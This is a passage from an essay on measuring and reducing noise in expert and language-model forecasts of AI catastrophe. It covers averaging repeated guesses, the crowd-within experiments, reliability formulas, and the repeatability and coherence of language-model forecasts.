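The model counts any variation unrelated to outcomes as noise, which is a more important limitation for repeated estimates. For example, a forecaster might always overrate the chance of coups and underrate the chance of treaties. These errors would recur in a retest, so they aren't occasion noise, but the model would count most of them as noise because they roughly cancel out across questions. It also counts consistent overconfidence as noise, along with mistakes that many forecasters make about a particular event.

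Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half. Getting each forecaster to give the same answer every time wouldn't necessarily reduce error by that much. The narrower measure of noise in inflation forecasts accounted for only 10% to 30% of squared error, and some of what it counted as noise was private information.

The BIN model can't break down the error in a single estimate of AI catastrophe because it requires the outcomes of many events. Its results for 30-day forecasts are also weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, where a lack of information may matter far more.

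### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

If accurate short-range forecasters agreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe, that might be a reason to trust their view. The XPT provided a test in 2025, when the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about various long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

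Noise could have hidden a real correlation between skill and belief. Someone's score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, and their single estimate of a long-term risk contains occasion noise. If the true correlation is 0.30, the attenuation formula gives the correlation that a survey would find on average. The last column shows how often a sample of 169 people, the size of the whole tournament, would then produce a statistically significant result.

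| Reliability of skill scores | Reliability of beliefs | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 32% |

These reliabilities are invented, but a low reliability for skill is plausible. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and nearly everyone does well on those. The participants may also have been too similar in skill to be distinguished with 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

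None of this shows that a correlation exists, since the survey would also find a correlation near zero if skill and belief were unrelated. With 169 people, an observed correlation of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.15. If the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, that interval corresponds to true correlations from −0.33 to 0.33. The better forecasters could therefore be somewhat more worried than the others, somewhat less worried, or no different.

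More participants would narrow the interval but would not make the questions more representative. All participants forecast the same 38 outcomes, and several concerned AI progress. If one surprising advance settled several questions at once, it would raise the scores of everyone who had expected fast progress, whatever their general forecasting skill. The institute expects the next large group of questions to be settled in 2030.

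### Why averaging helps

Asking someone several times and averaging the answers reduces occasion noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, named after Spearman and his critic William Brown, gives the improvement. If one answer has a reliability of r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true scores. Averaging k answers raises it by dividing the variance of independent errors by k while leaving the variance of true scores unchanged. If both variances are 1, a single answer has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Averaging two answers cuts the error variance to 0.5, which gives a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Averaging four cuts it to 0.25, which gives 1/1.25, or 0.80. The ceiling on validity is the square root of reliability, so it rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.89.

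The adviser said 12% when the government's threshold was 10%, so there was a 34% chance that the adviser's true score was below the threshold. If 12% had been the average of four independent answers (in log-odds), the noise would have been half as large and the chance would have been 21%. Some uncertainty would have remained because 12% is so close to 10%.

The formula assumes independent errors. If the adviser partly remembers earlier answers and the errors correlate at 0.4, averaging four answers raises reliability from 0.50 to only 0.65, slightly less than averaging two independent answers would. Even an unlimited number would not raise it above 0.71. The average of four answers given in one afternoon may therefore be less reliable than the average of two given a month apart.

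### Averaging one's own guesses

More reliable answers are not necessarily more accurate, so psychologists have tested whether people benefit from averaging their own guesses. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes a 2008 experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess for each. Some participants gave their second guesses immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger after three weeks, as we would expect if the delay made the errors in the two guesses less alike.

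Averaging works best when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an event happened in 1780 and someone guesses 1700 and then 1720. The errors are 80 and 60 years, and the average guess of 1710 is off by 70, which is no better on average than picking one of the guesses at random. If the second guess is 1840 instead, the errors are still 80 and 60 years, but the average guess of 1770 is off by only 10. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls this bracketing. Its experiments found that people commonly make the mistake of expecting the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge.

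People's first and second estimates might fall on either side of the truth more often if they argued against their first answer before giving another. To test this in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events. About half of the students then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a second estimate. The others simply estimated again.

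| Averaged with the first estimate | Reduction in error | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second estimate | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| An estimate made after arguing against the first | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another student's estimate | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

The reductions are in percentage points, measured against the error of the first estimate. Arguing against oneself reduced error a little over half as much as asking someone else did. It made 36 of the 50 students who tried it more accurate and 12 less accurate.

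White and Antonakis later reanalysed the data with another measure of accuracy and found that arguing against oneself had no advantage over simply estimating again. The dispute was partly about repeated answers. Students who estimated again gave the same date about 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who argued against themselves, and averaging two identical dates changes nothing. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the accuracy measure, but argued that the technique is meant to discourage repetition, so a measure that adjusts for repetition removes part of its effect.

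An expert who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12% could try the same method. They might suppose that 12% was too high, realise that they had ignored how companies might respond to early accidents, and give 4% as an alternative. The average would be 8%, or 7% if taken in log-odds. It would reflect more than one line of thought, but we can't tell from the experiment with historical dates whether 8% is better than 12%.

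Experts may also gain less than students do from averaging their own answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging each person's own answers improved accuracy among people without training. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave such similar answers that averaging them no longer helped. Fiechter and Kornell conclude that experts should consult other people instead. However, experts on AI catastrophe have never received feedback on such forecasts, so they may not resemble the trained participants.

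### Averaging across people

Averaging guesses from different people usually helps more than averaging repeated guesses from one person, because different people make different errors. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* that even the average of many guesses from one person was rarely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

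For example, suppose the squared error of a typical answer is 100 units, of which 30 come from mistakes everyone shares, 40 from each person's own lasting mistakes, and 30 from occasion noise.

| Answers averaged | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 100 |
| Two from the same person | 85 |
| Four from the same person | 77.5 |
| An unlimited number from the same person | 70 |
| One each from two people | 65 |
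| One each from ten people | 37 |
| One each from an unlimited number of people | 30 |

Averaging one person's repeated answers can remove only the 30 units of occasion noise, while averaging answers from two people halves both the occasion noise and the lasting personal mistakes. If the lasting mistakes are larger than the occasion noise, two people will always do better than one person asked any number of times. The result from the natural experiments therefore suggests that the lasting mistakes were larger.

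Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few people. *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) found that as few as two to six judges can improve probability estimates substantially. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

Averaging more forecasts does not remove the 30 units of shared error in the table. Shared error can come from a common bias or from information that everyone lacks, and the XPT provides an example. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the field 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%. Adding more superforecasters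 with the same expectations would have made the estimate of about 10% steadier but no more accurate.

Averaging can also fail to use everything people know. Suppose three experts start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but the combined evidence justifies a probability of 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3 and all three together multiply them by 12.7. If one expert had instead found a single piece of evidence and said 70% on three occasions, 70% would be right. A government needs to know which case it faces, and it can't work that out from three identical estimates.

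Discussion lets experts share such evidence, and the teams in the geopolitical tournament were better informed and less noisy than individuals. But discussion can spread mistakes. If ten experts adopt one persuasive colleague's error, their answers will be close together and averaging will no longer cancel that error. Asking for private estimates both before and after the discussion would preserve some of the benefit of independence.

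### Replacing the judge with a model

A researcher can remove occasion noise by replacing a person with a formula that imitates their judgments. The person judges many cases described by the same set of features, and the researcher fits the formula to predict those judgments from the features. The formula then always gives the same answer for identical cases.

In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 students rated whether it would be acceptable to build each of 50 hypothetical public utility plants, and did so again two weeks later. Regression models of the students' ratings were more repeatable than either the ratings themselves or models based on the students' own descriptions of how they decided. This supports building a model from a person's answers rather than their stated method, but the study could not measure accuracy because the hypothetical plants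 had no correct ratings.

Dawes showed in 1979 that simple linear rules, applied consistently to a few pieces of information, tend to be more accurate than people's overall judgments (cited in Suchecki and Florès, 2026, *Answering the persona, not the person*). This can hold even when the weights are imperfect.

An expert could estimate the risk of AI catastrophe in 50 invented scenarios that differ in the speed of AI progress, the strength of regulation and the number of competing companies. An equation fitted to those estimates would show how the expert responds to each feature, with much of the noise averaged out. But it would leave out anything the expert knows that isn't among the features, and it would reproduce any bias in the expert's answers. Researchers also couldn't check whether it was more accurate than the expert, so its main use would be to show experts where their answers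 are inconsistent.

### Quantiles instead of probabilities

A different response format might also help. Zhu and colleagues compared two formats for forecasting quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Participants gave either probabilities for ranges of values or quantiles, which are the values that match stated probabilities from 5% to 95%.

People's accuracy scores in the first and last surveys correlated at 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Participants switched formats between those surveys, so each figure compares accuracy on different questions. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variance in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, but only 17% for probabilities.

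These are strong results for identifying skilled forecasters quickly. A skill score with a reliability of 0.58 can correlate with another measure at no more than 0.76, compared with 0.51 for a score with a reliability of 0.26. But these figures describe how reliably the scores rank people by accuracy, not how closely people repeat their answers. The two formats also used different scoring rules, which may explain part of the gap in reliability. Some participants clearly misunderstood the quantile format, because their values did not rise from the 5% level to the 95% level.

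The format also suits AI catastrophe poorly, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A survey could ask for the year by which the probability reaches 5%, but someone who thinks it never will has no year to give. Quantiles would work better for related quantities, such as the highest annual death toll from AI before 2050.

### Structured reasoning

The best evidence for structured reasoning comes from the tutorial in the geopolitical tournament, because the organisers assigned it at random. It advised forecasters to look for similar past events, average predictions from different sources and watch for common biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it also taught people to distinguish finer degrees of probability, such as 90% (odds of 9 to 1) from 95% (19 to 1). They can't say which part of the tutorial reduced the noise, and some of the advice is hard to follow when there are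 no similar past events.

Written explanations may help identify people who reason well. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to score forecasters' written reasoning. The scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' overall accuracy. Averaging probably explains much of the difference, because luck and noise cancel out over a forecaster's many answers. The study doesn't show that writing explanations improves forecasts, since good forecasters may simply write better explanations.

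Breaking a question into smaller parts is another option. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that one such structured method can increase the benefit of averaging one's own guesses, but notes disagreement about how large and robust that benefit is. For small probabilities, splitting a question can introduce new errors. Judging several routes to catastrophe separately can inflate the total, and multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps can give far too low a result if the steps tend to happen together.

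### Repeated runs of language models

Noise is easy to measure in language models. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times in separate sessions, none of which contains the earlier answers. This is close to Lord and Novick's thought experiment, in which a person's memory is erased between tests. A hundred answers would give the standard deviation of the noise to within about 14%, and their average would contain only a tenth as much noise as a single answer.

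Models' forecasts can be very repeatable. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses rather than between repeated forecasts from the same response. Like any reliability coefficient, that percentage depends on how much the cases differ, so it doesn't show that a model would be equally reliable on a single question about AI catastrophe.

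Researchers can reduce the variation further by setting a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that retesting is still necessary, because small differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates can change the answers. It also recommends testing different wordings of the same question. A model that gives 3% every time for one wording and 9% every time for another has no noise between runs, but its answer still depends on the researcher's arbitrary choice of wording.

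A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. *OracleProto* (2026) tested 27 language model configurations on forecasting questions, running each question three times. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, answered 79.7% of the questions correctly at least once but only 49.7% correctly all three times. It gave the same wrong answer three times on 12% of the questions, so a vote among the three runs could not correct those errors. Across all configurations, the share of questions with the same wrong answer every time ranged from 10.3% to 19.7%.

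A model's consistency also can't be used to measure the consistency of the person it imitates. Suchecki and Florès used two models to imitate 14,000 respondents to a European survey, based on each person's characteristics. The models' answers varied little between runs, but their correlations with the respondents' actual answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. Asking a model to answer as a particular AI expert would therefore reveal little about how much that expert's answers vary.

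#### Agreement across repeats and consistency across questions

Agreement between repeated answers is different from coherence, the logical consistency of answers to related questions. The Dutch panel's estimates of survival were nearly always coherent but changed between surveys. A model could instead give repeatable but incoherent answers, such as 7% for human extinction caused by AI and 5% for human extinction from any cause in every run.

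In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) measured noise in four models that are now old by repeating identical questions, and tested coherence by combining the models' answers about related events. Larger models were less noisy and more coherent, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths also point out that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent but wrong.

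Consistency across questions may still be a useful sign of accuracy. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compared nine AI forecasting systems on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. A reviewing model looked for groups of forecasts that made little sense together and adjusted them. For example, a system might give an 8% chance that Russia would invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it would invade Austria. These forecasts break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia invaded another European country, it would very likely invade Austria. Despite its title, the study did not measure agreement between repeated answers to the same question.

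The most accurate system needed an average adjustment of 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate needed 2.04. Across all nine systems, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The adjustments improved every system's Brier score, though the improvement was statistically significant for only four.

However, the reviewing model had to use its own knowledge to decide that an invasion of Austria was implausible. The size of its adjustments may therefore partly reflect how much each system disagreed with a competent second forecaster. FutureSearch also notes that a system that answered 50% to every question would be perfectly consistent but useless.

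FutureSearch suggests using consistency to judge forecasts that nobody can check for decades, because measuring it doesn't require outcomes. The same method could be used on a human expert's answers about AI catastrophe, pandemics and nuclear war. But the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that were settled within weeks or months, and an expert's beliefs about 2100 could be consistent with each other yet rest on a false assumption about AI.
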